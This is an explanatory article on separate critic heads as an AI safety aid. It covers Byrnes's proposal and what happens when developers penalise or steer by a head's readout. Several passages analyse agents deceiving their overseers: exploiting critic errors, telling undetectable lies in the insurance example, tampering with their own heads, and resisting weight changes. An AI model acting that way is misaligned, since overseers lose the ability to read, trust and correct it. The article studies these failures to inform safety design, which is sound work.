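# What happens to critic-head readouts when developers train on them

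## What are separate critic heads, and what can developers read from them?

A critic head is an output of an AI agent's neural network that learns to predict one future signal from what the agent is doing or considering. The signal might be pain, an operator's approval or the satisfaction of curiosity. Agents with a critic usually have a single output that predicts overall reward. An agent with separate critic heads has many, one for each kind of signal, and a developer can read each one to find out why the agent favors a plan.

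Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposed this arrangement in January 2021 in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. He offered it as a modest aid to controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI with human-level or greater ability across most tasks. When one of the numbers looks bad, developers may be tempted to train the agent until the number improves, but the agent's conduct may stay the same. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an agent against its critic heads, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained language models against other kinds of monitor.

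### Reward, value, actor and critic

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

Value is the total reward an agent can expect from the current step onward, whereas a reward is for a single step. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) use a small grid in which every ordinary step gives the agent a reward of −0.04 and the end squares give +1 or −1. If the agent makes two ordinary moves from a square and then a third onto the winning square, the starting square's value is −0.04 − 0.04 + 1 = 0.92, even though the next reward is negative. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying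 them by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for each step of delay.

A value function gives this expected total for every state, or for every action in every state. It always depends on a policy, because the reward an agent can expect depends on its later actions. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) treats a value function as the exact answer to a precise question about future reward, and calls a learned approximation accurate to the extent that it matches that answer. A readout, the number a critic head produces for the current thought or plan, is therefore a forecast that later events can prove wrong.

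Many systems have two modules, an actor and a critic. The actor selects actions, and the critic estimates their value and returns an error that the actor uses to improve its policy, as *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains. In a neural network, the critic is often a small final layer, or head, on top of a much larger network, called the trunk. The head takes the trunk's internal features as its input.

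The error comes from temporal-difference learning. The critic does not wait for the final outcome. It compares its estimate for one state with the reward that arrives next plus its own estimate for the state after that:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, r is the reward between them, and V is the critic's estimate. The critic then adjusts V(s) to remove a fraction of the error δ.

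Suppose every estimate on the grid starts at zero, the critic corrects each error in full and there is no discounting. After one run, the square next to the goal has the value 1, and the two squares before it each have the value −0.04. On the second run, the middle square rises to 0.96. The first square reaches its correct value of 0.92 only on the third run, because information about the goal moves back one square per run. Temporal-difference learning is decades old and still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as one of the ideas that drive modern deep reinforcement learning, including actor-critic methods.

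### The 2021 proposal

Byrnes began with two shortcomings of using a single value. Suppose a developer discovers that an AGI is thinking about its own thought processes. It could be planning to sabotage the developer's monitoring tools, or harmlessly trying to reason better. A single critic would assign the thought a high value in either case, so the developer can't tell from that value which it is doing.

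The other shortcoming is that if the designers remove one part of the reward, the critic keeps predicting the old reward for a while. The correction spreads backwards step by step, as it does on the grid. Byrnes gives the example of a person who abruptly stops getting any satisfaction from being admired. The person soon stops telling jokes, but a habit of watching football, which developed over years because it helped them fit in with friends, fades much later. Someone who changes an AGI's reward for safety reasons would want the change to take effect without this delay.

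The proposal relies on the fact that reward in such an agent would normally be a sum of parts that mean different things to its designers. One part might reward the agent for predicting speech sounds, another for following yesterday's command, another for following last week's. An ordinary system adds these up before the learning algorithm sees them. Byrnes's version works as follows:

1. The software keeps the reward components separate and passes all of them to the learning algorithm.
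2. The critic learns one value for each component. Temporal-difference learning needs no new machinery for this, since each head i has its own reward rᵢ and its own error, δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s).
3. When the agent compares plans, it adds the head values together and prefers the plan with the higher total.
4. Policy learning stays as it was. The algorithm adds the separate errors into one total error, which trains the actor.

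In its general form the third step is a weighted sum:

total value of a plan = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

Each V is a head's readout for the plan, and each w is a weight the designers choose. In the basic version, every weight is 1. A critic head that counts towards this total is called a drive head. Designers could add other heads purely for monitoring.

Ranking plans and policy learning still use a single number because both need one. An agent cannot rank plans without a common scale, and policy learning adjusts how likely a thought is to come up, which is also a single quantity. Byrnes considered learning a separate policy for every component but rejected the idea because he guessed it would take several times as much computation. He guessed that going from one value output to twenty would add only a few percent.

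According to Byrnes, none of this changes what the agent does. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so the claim holds exactly for a critic that keeps its estimates in a table. It can hold only approximately in a network with a shared trunk, because fitting twenty predictions shapes the trunk's features differently from fitting one. Byrnes thought the difference would, if anything, make the predictions more accurate, since the separate components give the network some information about how the reward works. He reported no test of this and labelled the whole post as brainstorming.

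### Two plans with the same total

A hypothetical agent has three drive heads, each with a weight of 1. One predicts reward from satisfying curiosity, another predicts reward from helping the operator, and the third predicts negative reward from violating norms. Plan A is to repair a fault the operator reported, and Plan B is to explore an unfamiliar part of the computer network. The scores in this example are invented.

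| Critic head | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Helping the operator | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Norm violation | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A conventional critic would give both plans 0.8, so a developer who saw only that number could not tell them apart. With separate heads, the developer can see that plan A scores well mostly because the agent expects it to help the operator, while plan B's score comes almost entirely from curiosity and includes a somewhat larger expected penalty for breaking norms.

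The breakdown remains available even when a plan is many steps from any reward. Byrnes describes a thought that scores well because it follows a brainstorming strategy that has helped with proving theorems, which has helped with debugging code, and so on through many more steps to a reward. Each head learns from its own later predictions, so the curiosity head carries value from curiosity back along the chain, and another head does the same for helping. The developer can see where the thought's value ultimately comes from without understanding the thought.

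### Byrnes's model of the brain

Within months Byrnes came to believe that the human brain works roughly as he had proposed, and the idea became part of his wider model of motivation. An essay in the magazine Asterisk presents that model to general readers. The model divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem (chiefly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum) acquires its contents during life. The Steering Subsystem (chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem) is largely hardwired by evolution and supplies the signals that direct the learning.

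In this model, decisions run in a loop. A Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought, which can be a plan, memory or perception. A large set of Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, then grades it. Each assessor learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or crying, and can use any feature of the learned world model to do so. Thinking about eating candy is enough to raise the prediction of sweetness before any candy is in sight.

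The Steering Subsystem has no concept of candy, colleagues or tax returns, so the grades give its fixed circuits a scorecard they can use. It combines the scorecard with direct information about pain, hunger and similar states into an overall verdict that Byrnes calls valence. A thought with high valence persists and can guide action, while one with very negative valence gives way to another thought.

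The parts correspond closely to those of the machine-learning design. The Thought Generator combines the actor with the world model, whose features are the trunk. The Thought Assessors are the critic heads. The Steering Subsystem supplies the innate signals that the heads learn to predict and contains the rule for combining the readouts. The simplest such rule is a weighted sum, but Byrnes allows for more complicated ones. For example, in an animal starved of salt, a predicted taste of salt can override a learned expectation that something bad is about to happen.

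The Asterisk essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, and notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Both findings are consistent with a brain that has many separate training signals, but they don't establish that the brain keeps separate forecasts and adds them up.

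The engineering proposal doesn't require the neuroscience, because a developer could give several critic heads to any actor-critic agent, brain-like or not. But its importance depends on whether AGI will be brain-like. Byrnes expects that it will be, and Asterisk points out that his model of the brain would have little to offer AI safety if large language models were enough to reach AGI.

### Ersatz interpretability

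Byrnes calls what critic heads provide "ersatz interpretability", meaning an inferior substitute for the real thing. He defines real interpretability as the ability to look into any part of a trained model and understand what it is doing, why, and how. With critic heads, developers get answers only to a fixed list of questions, which might include whether the current thought involves eating, or at least things the agent has come to associate with eating.

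In the example, the score of 0.9 shows that plan B is expected to satisfy curiosity, but not what the agent would explore, and the score of −0.2 doesn't show which norm is at risk. If the plan also involved disabling a monitoring tool, the readouts would show this only if one of the innate signals was related to monitoring tools or to the disapproval that disabling them usually brings. The designers have to think of the question beforehand and build a signal that can train a head to predict the answer.

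Even so, a short list of readouts is more useful than a single number, from which a developer can infer nothing about motive. Byrnes wrote in 2021 that he did not expect the reward system to provide a complete solution to interpretability, and hoped only to make that system "less than totally useless" for the purpose.

### Changing motives at once

The other benefit Byrnes claims is control. If the designers decide that a component was a mistake, they can leave it out of the sum the next time the agent compares plans. With the weight on curiosity at zero, plan A scores 0.6 and plan B −0.1, so the agent clearly prefers plan A instead of rating the two equally, without any retraining. Byrnes compares this to a car, whose wheels have to respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel. He also mentions rules other than a sum, such as taking the minimum across heads, so that the agent acts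 only when a plan scores well on every component.

Commenters on the 2021 post pointed out that reinforcement-learning researchers already had mathematics for this. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that reward is a weighted sum of features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as the food and water an animal obtains. A successor feature ψᵢ is the discounted total of feature φᵢ that the agent can expect under its policy, so it is a critic head under another name. The value of an action is then

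Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + … + wₙψₙ(s, a)

When the animal goes from hungry to thirsty, the weights change but the successor features stay the same. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) adds that any temporal-difference method can learn successor features, which give a policy's value under any set of weights.

Barreto and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation in which an agent collected objects in four rooms on the way to a goal. The rewards for each kind of object changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of the better of two comparison methods. This is evidence that separate predictions help an agent adapt when its rewards change. But the tasks were simple, and the agents also stored predictions for the policies they had learned on earlier tasks and chose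 among them, which Byrnes's design does not do. They did not test whether a person could learn anything from the separate numbers.

*Successor Feature Representations* (2021) identifies as a limitation that the reward has to be a weighted sum of the features. Barreto and colleagues note that this assumption excludes nothing in principle, since a designer can always include the whole reward as one of the features. But a head that predicts the whole reward is no more informative than a single critic, which defeats the purpose of having separate heads.

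A more serious qualification to instant control is that every head forecasts the future under the current policy. When the designers change the weights, the new total is the value of carrying on as before, judged by the new standard. It is not the value of the best behaviour under that standard, which the agent has yet to learn. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on what the agent loses in the meantime. For an agent with a single stored policy, one that was optimal under the old weights, the bound comes to

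loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φmax × ‖w_new − w_old‖ + ε)

where φmax is the largest size that the list of features can take, ‖w_new − w_old‖ is the distance between the new and old weights, and ε is the error in the value estimates. The guarantee is better for small changes of weight than for large ones, and it is loose for far-sighted agents: with γ at 0.99 the factor in front is 200.

Byrnes acknowledges a related gap, which is that changing the weights does not change the actor, so old ideas will still come up and the agent may act on some of them out of habit. He argues that this matters little for safety because the dangerous behaviour would be new and clever plans, and an agent would almost certainly consult its critic while working those out. His argument depends on how a future system would think, and it is weakest for an agent with a very capable actor that seldom needs to compare alternatives.

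One commenter questioned whether the delay exists in a model-based agent, which plans using a model of the world. Such an agent could look ahead, find that a scenario no longer brings any reward, and change course immediately. Byrnes did not quite agree, because "model-based" covers many algorithms, some of which still rely on learned values when they plan. He did concede that an agent with long-term goals may try to keep people from changing its weights, which is a separate problem.

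### Precedents for reading the heads

The same commenters named two systems more directly relevant to reading an agent's predictions. One is Horde, a robot-learning architecture built by Sutton and colleagues, in which many small learners, called demons, each learn a value function that answers one predictive or goal-directed question. The other is OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI added prediction heads to help people infer the agent's intentions from forecasts such as which enemy buildings it would soon help destroy.

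### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until the school's funding depends on them. Teachers then drill pupils in exam questions, and results can rise faster than knowledge.

A readout is a measure in this sense. Suppose the developers are unhappy with plan B's norm-violation readout of −0.2 and train the agent to produce plans with readouts closer to zero. The agent may come to respect the norms. It may instead come to favour plans that break them in ways the head never learned to detect, or the training may alter the features in the trunk so that the head no longer responds to violations it used to detect. The readout moves closer to zero in all three cases, so the developers can't tell from it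 which one has happened. The question is whether a readout that has improved under training still measures what it did before, and, if not, whether developers could detect the change from anything else in the agent.

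## How far can a readout be trusted before anyone trains on it?

A readout can mislead developers before they train on it. A critic head learns from experience, so it may come to respond to the wrong feature of a situation. If it is a drive head, the agent also prefers plans that score well on it, including plans that the head scores too highly. Both problems limit legibility, which is how well a human observer can learn from a readout what the designers intended it to show. A penalty on the readout can only destroy whatever legibility is left.

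This argument comes mostly from Byrnes, who supports it with animal learning, introspection and everyday examples. He reports no measurements of how often an artificial agent's critic heads are wrong.

### How a head learns what to respond to

When an innate signal arrives unexpectedly, the learning algorithm has to connect it to something in the agent's current thought, a step called credit assignment. Byrnes's first approximation of how the brain does this is "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit." He regards this as a simple process that people do not consciously control.

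The same rule follows from ordinary machine learning if we assume that a head's readout is a weighted sum of the trunk's features. Byrnes uses a similar simplification for the brain in his 2026 post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

V = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here xⱼ is how active feature j is in the current thought, and θⱼ is the strength the head has learned to give that feature. After a prediction error δ, each strength changes by

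Δθⱼ = α δ xⱼ

where α is the learning rate. An inactive feature has x = 0, so its strength stays the same. Every active feature changes, whether or not it had anything to do with the signal.

This can create spurious associations. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television show, when someone punches him in the back. If his brain updated immediately, thinking about the show would later make him expect back pain. He believes the brain mostly prevents this by getting the timing right, although a weak false association may remain. A comment under his 2021 post *Reward Is Not Enough* suggests that credit goes mainly to whatever became active about half a second before the error.

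Good timing does not help if the agent is wrong about the cause. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes describes being punched by Tessa, mistaking her for her identical twin, Jessa, and then becoming nervous around Jessa. A high pain readout for a plan to visit Jessa would accurately reflect the agent's reaction but mislead a developer about the danger.

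The other error is harder to notice. Once a head predicts a signal well, its prediction error falls to zero and learning stops, so the first adequate predictor tends to stay in place even if another would have done equally well. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers" and thinks it is related to blocking, an effect in animal learning.

Suppose an operator has a misconduct button that sends the agent a signal of −1, and at first presses it only when customers complain about careless work. The head learns a strength of −1 for the feature "someone is complaining". Later the agent tells some lies, customers complain about them, and the operator presses the button. The head already predicts −1 from the complaints, so the prediction error δ is zero and the feature "the agent is lying" keeps a strength of zero. The readout is therefore zero for a plan to tell a lie that nobody will complain about. The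 head would start to respond to lying only if an auditor found such a lie and pressed the button, because the prediction of zero would then be wrong.

Designers can prevent some of these errors by restricting which features a head receives. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they do not learn to associate tastes with shocks or sounds with vomiting. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive information about taste but not about sound. The restriction speeds up learning, but the head can never respond to anything outside its inputs.

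### When the readout and the agent's beliefs differ

A head may also fail to reflect something the agent already knows. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he is confident it would cause intense feelings, the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved, because reading about a drug hardly trains his Thought Assessors. Conversely, when he crosses a narrow footbridge that he knows is safe, he is frightened enough to turn back.

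A norm-violation readout can be near zero even when the agent's world model accurately predicts that the plan will break the norms, because the head may never have learned to respond to that prediction. This matters most for rare and serious harms, which an agent may know about only from descriptions.

### Why the parts of the agent work against each other

*Reward Is Not Enough* explains why training every part of an agent on a single reward would make its perception unreliable. Byrnes imagines a man, Ned, whose entire brain changes after a bad experience to make that experience less likely. While camping, Ned hears a scuttling noise, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less inclined to camp in the outback, which is sensible. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a black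 shape like that one as a spider.

According to Byrnes, the brain avoids this by training its parts on different signals. The Thought Generator learns partly by predicting sensory input and partly by producing thoughts with high valence. Each Thought Assessor learns to predict accurately, so Ned's Thought Assessors should continue to predict danger from the spider even though he would prefer not to be in danger.

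The drawback is that the Thought Generator and the Thought Assessors can work against each other. When a boss once yelled at Byrnes, he very much wanted not to cry, but his Thought Assessors predicted crying, and he cried. He could not lower the prediction just by deciding to.

But he can raise it indirectly. Imagining kittens shivering in the cold rain makes him slightly tearful, because the features of his world model that represent the kittens are also inputs to the assessor that predicts crying. A developer watching that readout would correctly conclude that tears were likely, but might also think something sad had really happened.

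### The pressure from plan search

A drive head is under similar pressure whenever the agent chooses between plans. Byrnes argues that a system searching for thoughts with high valence is also, in effect, searching for ways to make the valence calculation go wrong. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the agent selects plans that score well, whether they are good or a head has overrated them.

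A small statistical model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent compares 100 equally good plans using three drive heads with equal weights, and each head makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √3, or about 0.17. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the agent will overrate the plan it chooses by about 0.43. Each head contributes about 0.14 of this, even though its average error across all 100 plans is zero.

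The least accurate head overestimates the most. When the errors are independent, each head's share of the overestimate is proportional to its variance multiplied by the square of its weight. If the norm-violation head has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the others stay at 0.1, it accounts for two-thirds of the overestimate. Its readout for the chosen plan is about 0.41 too favourable on average, so a plan with a true score of −0.6 would typically read about −0.2.

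The effect is smaller when some plans are much better than others, because real differences then decide most choices. It also depends on how the agent finds its plans. Someone who generates 10,000 pictures of faces and keeps the five that a face classifier scores highest will probably still have five pictures of faces. But a Thought Generator learns from the scores rather than only drawing plans at random, so if one kind of plan exploits an error, it can learn to produce more of that kind.

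Experience corrects some of these errors. When the agent carries out an overrated plan and the innate signal is worse than the head predicted, the head learns from the difference. But an undetected lie may never trigger the signal, in which case nothing corrects the error. The errors most likely to survive are those the designers' signals also miss, which is where developers would most want an independent warning.

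### How much control the agent has over its heads

Byrnes doubts that the Thought Generator directly controls credit assignment. If people could decide what their Thought Assessors learned, the assessors would soon stop giving useful guidance, so he expects evolution to have made such control difficult. He adds that this matches introspection. He does think people have some indirect control. For example, someone who hates an activity can come to like it by thinking the right thoughts at the right times.

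The clearest route is through attention, as *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* describes. A person who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent cannot adopt the belief at will, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50 results, and avoid thinking about how biased the search was. They will then sincerely believe it, because their world model learns from the evidence it receives. Critic heads take the world model's features as input, so a biased selection of evidence can distort the readouts even if the learning algorithms work correctly.

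Motivated reasoning can also leave a plan incomplete. Byrnes gives the example of an engineer trying to think of ways a new product might fail. The thought of failure is unpleasant, so the engineer is tempted to stop at the slightest excuse. Similarly, when an agent with a norm-violation drive head starts to imagine how a plan might break a norm, the total value falls, and the agent could turn to another thought. The head would then evaluate the plan without its troubling consequences, and its readout would look better than it should.

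People are less prone to motivated reasoning when a false belief would soon hurt them. Most do not deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they will get wet if they are wrong. Motivated reasoning is more common in areas such as politics, where a false belief does not immediately harm the person who holds it. Readouts should likewise be more reliable about consequences the agent will soon experience than about distant ones.

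An AGI might have more control over its heads than a human has over their Thought Assessors, because it could access its own software and change the settings. Byrnes does not expect designers to be able to prevent a highly intelligent agent from doing this. He hopes that an agent will be too incompetent to interfere early in training, and that by the time it is capable it will be corrigible, meaning that it wants people to be able to understand and correct it. *Reward Is Not Enough* calls any gap between these stages the "Fraught Valley". During that gap, the agent could tamper with its heads and would have no reason to leave them alone.

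### Is this the inner alignment problem?

Byrnes asks whether people could trust the heads if their readouts indicated that a very powerful AGI's plan would almost certainly not violate human norms. He answers that this is essentially the problem of inner alignment. In *The technical alignment problem*, outer alignment means that the innate signals match what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the Thought Assessors match those signals. This definition of inner alignment covers Thought Assessors in general, but most of his examples concern the value function, which predicts overall valence and directly affects the agent's choices.

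Several of the problems apply equally to a head that only makes predictions, which the agent doesn't use to choose a plan. One is that many rules can fit the same training history. A head that learned from punishments for lying might respond to lying or to getting caught lying, and these rules give different readouts only when the agent expects to get away with it. The danger is greatest for new ideas, because when an agent first thinks of killing its operator or hacking its own reward signal, the head can only compare parts of the thought with earlier experiences.

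Byrnes also describes an ontological crisis, in which an agent has to rebuild part of its understanding of the world. An AGI that aims to do what a person wants may at first regard that person as having a single consistent set of goals. When it later learns that people have contradictory desires, it is no longer clear what its aim refers to. A head that predicts the person's approval takes its input from the same changing world model, so its readout may become unreliable too.

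An agent searching for a plan has no direct reason to favour plans overrated by a predictive head that does not count towards the total. In the statistical model, this head's average error for the chosen plan is zero if its errors are independent of the drive heads' errors, but they may not be, because all the heads share a trunk. If the predictive head's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the error in the total, its readout for the chosen plan will be about 0.13 too favourable on average, nearly as much as the 0.14 for each of the three equal drive heads. An agent that learns that people act on the readout may also have an indirect reason to influence it.

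Inner alignment is also not enough to make a readout legible. In the misconduct button example, nobody presses the button after an undetected lie, so a readout of zero accurately predicts the signal. It misleads only a developer who thinks the head measures honesty. An accurate total also doesn't guarantee that its parts are accurate. If the curiosity head is 0.3 too high and the norm-violation head is 0.3 too low, the errors cancel and the total is correct, but the heads give the wrong explanation for it.

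For drive heads, perfect accuracy would be dangerous. A plan to hack the Steering Subsystem and set valence to its maximum would produce a huge signal, so a value function that predicted this correctly would make the plan very attractive to the agent. Byrnes therefore does not want the value function to learn this, even though its prediction would be more accurate and the agent, by his definition, better inner-aligned. A head that only makes predictions does not have this conflict. If it predicted implausibly high operator approval, developers could treat that as a warning of tampering, and the prediction would not make the plan more appealing to the agent.

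## What changes when an agent is penalised or rewarded for a readout?

A readout penalty is a term in an agent's reward or training loss that grows with a readout. Developers might add one when an agent keeps planning to break norms. The penalty will probably lower the readout, but its other effects depend on where it enters the system. It can change which plans the agent picks, what the agent learns to do, or the numbers the head produces.

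Except where a source is named, the calculations below are new. They apply standard mathematics to Byrnes's design, and nobody appears to have checked them on an agent with critic heads. Earlier examples gave bad signals negative values. For simplicity, this section counts them as positive, so a head that predicts five presses of the misconduct button reads 5, and the penalty is subtracted from the agent's score.

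### Steering by a readout

The simplest response to a bad readout involves no training. When the agent compares plans, the software subtracts some multiple λ of the readout from each plan's total:

w₁V₁ + … + wₖVₖ + … + wₙVₙ − λVₖ = w₁V₁ + … + (wₖ − λ)Vₖ + … + wₙVₙ

This is the same as lowering that head's weight by λ. Plans A and B from the earlier example both had a total of 0.8, with curiosity readouts of 0.2 and 0.9. Subtracting half the curiosity readout leaves 0.7 for plan A and 0.35 for plan B, the same totals the agent would get with a curiosity weight of 0.5.

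Byrnes calls changing the weights in this way "real-time steering". *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability* treats reading and control as separate reasons for having many heads, but both use the same readouts. Once developers steer by a readout, the agent's choices depend on it, and its search for plans favours those that the head misjudges in a way that raises their score.

How much this matters depends on the head's final weight. If developers lower a drive head's weight from 1 to zero, the agent stops choosing plans for their score on that head, so the readout becomes more trustworthy. A monitor-only head, which people may read but doesn't affect the agent's choices or training, starts with a weight of zero. Subtracting λ times its readout gives it a weight of −λ and turns it into a drive head. In the earlier model of 100 equally good plans, a head with independent errors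 and no influence on the choice was correct on average for the chosen plan. With a weight of −1 alongside two ordinary drive heads, it would read about 0.14 too low.

Steering leaves the network unchanged. The head still gives the same readout for the same plan, and developers can restore the old weight at any time. If they also use the new weight in the total error that trains the actor, the change becomes harder to reverse, because the agent gradually learns to generate different plans.

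### Penalising the agent through its reward

Developers can instead subtract λ times the readout from the agent's reward for its actions. Training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each of the network's parameters. The penalty is attached if the gradient passes through the head, and detached if the training software treats the readout as a fixed number, which stops the gradient from passing through.

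Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write out the difference for language models that developers train against a score computed from the model's own activations. For a single score v on a course of action τ, their formula reduces to

gradient of the average penalty = E[v ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇v]

where π(τ) is the probability that the agent takes that course of action, E is an average over what the agent does, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The part containing log π makes high-scoring courses of action less likely. The part containing ∇v lowers the score of a course of action without changing the action. A detached penalty keeps only the log π part, while an attached penalty keeps both.

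So a detached penalty acts on conduct, which is what developers want. But the agent can satisfy it in more than one way, because

readout = true expected signal + head error

The agent reduces its penalty by λ if it cuts the expected signal by one unit, or if it switches to a plan whose signal the head underestimates by one more unit. Training will tend towards whichever change loses less task reward. When misconduct is what makes a plan earn more task reward, cutting the signal means giving up the extra reward, whereas exploiting the head's error may not reduce task reward at all.

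The signal is also an imperfect record of what developers care about. If we ignore false alarms, it equals the harm done minus the harm that no sensor registers, so

readout = harm − undetected harm + head error

Developers want the first of these quantities to fall. But the agent's penalty falls just as much if undetected harm rises or the error becomes more negative.

If developers add the penalty to the reward component that trains the penalised head, the head will learn to predict a mixture of the original signal and the penalty. They can avoid this by giving the penalty its own component and critic head. They could then also see how much of a plan's total comes from predicted penalties.

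Unlike steering, a penalty in the reward takes time to affect decisions. The heads and the actor have to learn about it from experience.

### Why penalising every step distorts the agent's priorities

Suppose the head is perfectly accurate and the developers subtract λ times its readout at every step. The readout at step t is the discounted total of all later signals:

V(sₜ) = cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜ₊₂ + …

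where c is the signal at each step. A signal that arrives at step n appears in the readout at step 0, again at step 1, and so on until it arrives, which makes n + 1 readouts altogether. At step t, its contribution is γⁿ⁻ᵗ. The agent discounts a penalty at that step by γᵗ, so every one of these contributions comes to γⁿ when measured from the start. The agent therefore gives the signal a total weight of

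λ(n + 1)γⁿ

If the developers had penalised the signal directly, its weight would have been λγⁿ. The table compares the two for λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Steps until the signal | Weight if developers penalise the signal | Weight if they penalise every readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 3.87 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 2.55 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.26 |

A harm nine steps away therefore counts almost four times as much as the same harm now. The distortion is greater for far-sighted agents. With γ at 0.99, a harm 99 steps away has a weight of about 37.

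The penalty gives distant harms extra weight only if the head predicts them early. If a harm at step 9 follows nine steps of recognisable preparation, the agent incurs the penalty ten times, for a total of 3.87. If those nine steps look like ordinary work, the readout stays close to zero until the last step, and the total penalty is about 0.39. The agent is therefore penalised less for sudden harms, at least until the head learns to predict them from the ordinary-looking steps.

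Penalising the readout once, when the agent adopts the plan, restores the normal weight of γⁿ. Developers could also penalise the average readout or the highest one. Fel and colleagues note that this choice affects how easily a model can evade the score.

### A penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement-learning researchers have long known that shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns, can backfire. One agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal ended up riding in a loop, because it could collect the extra reward on every lap.

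Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that does not have this problem. Designers assign each state a number Φ, called its potential, and give the agent an extra reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, whatever potential the designers choose. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may lead to a worse policy unless the designers can assume something more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by characterising all the changes that preserve the best policies.

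A readout V can serve as the potential Φ. If Φ = −λV, the extra reward is λV(s) − λγV(s′), so the agent loses reward when the readout rises and gains it when the readout falls. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the methods on a walking task and likewise distinguishes direct shaping, which adds the current value of Φ to the reward, from potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in Φ.

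Suppose two routes begin in the same state, and λ and γ are both 1. The readouts are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 on the first route and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on the second, and both routes end with a readout of zero. A penalty on the level of the readout subtracts 1.1 from the agent's reward on the first route and 0.4 on the second, so it favours the second. Potential-based shaping adds 0.2 on either route, because the rises and falls cancel and leave only the starting readout.

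A critic head's readout for a given state changes as the head learns. According to *Reward Shaping*, the 1999 result covered only fixed potentials, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it to changing ones in 2012. The guarantee can therefore hold while the head is still learning, provided the software uses each readout as it stood when the agent was in that state.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial value estimates include the potential. Such a readout penalty therefore has the same effect as giving the agent pessimistic initial estimates for states with high readouts, which experience then corrects. Wiewiora warns that a poor choice of potential can slow learning badly, and an agent that explores very little may not gather enough experience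 to correct these estimates.

A potential-based penalty therefore gives the agent no lasting reason to exploit the head's errors or to behave better. A penalty on the level of the readout can change what the agent eventually does, but for the same reason it makes exploiting the errors worthwhile.

### Four plans under a detached penalty

Imagine an agent that sells insurance. Its operator presses the misconduct button whenever a customer complains, and a critic head predicts the number of presses. The developers penalise the agent once per plan, with λ = 1. The agent can think of four plans:

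- **P** is to sell honestly. The agent expects one complaint, from a customer who misunderstands the policy.
- **Q** is to lie in a familiar way, which leads to five complaints.
- **R** is to lie in a new way. It also leads to five complaints, but the head predicts only one.
- **S** is to tell lies that no customer will ever discover.

| Plan | Task value | True signal | Readout | Score with penalty | Score after the head learns from R |
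|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| R | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| S | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the agent knows only about P and Q, the penalty works as intended. The agent would choose Q on task value alone, but with the penalty it chooses P and sells honestly. If it also thinks of R, it will choose R, and if it thinks of S, it will choose S.

Increasing the penalty doesn't help. P beats Q at any λ above 0.75, but no λ makes P beat R, because both have a readout of 1 and so lose the same amount. S beats P by 3 + λ, so a stronger penalty makes the undetectable lies more attractive relative to honest selling.

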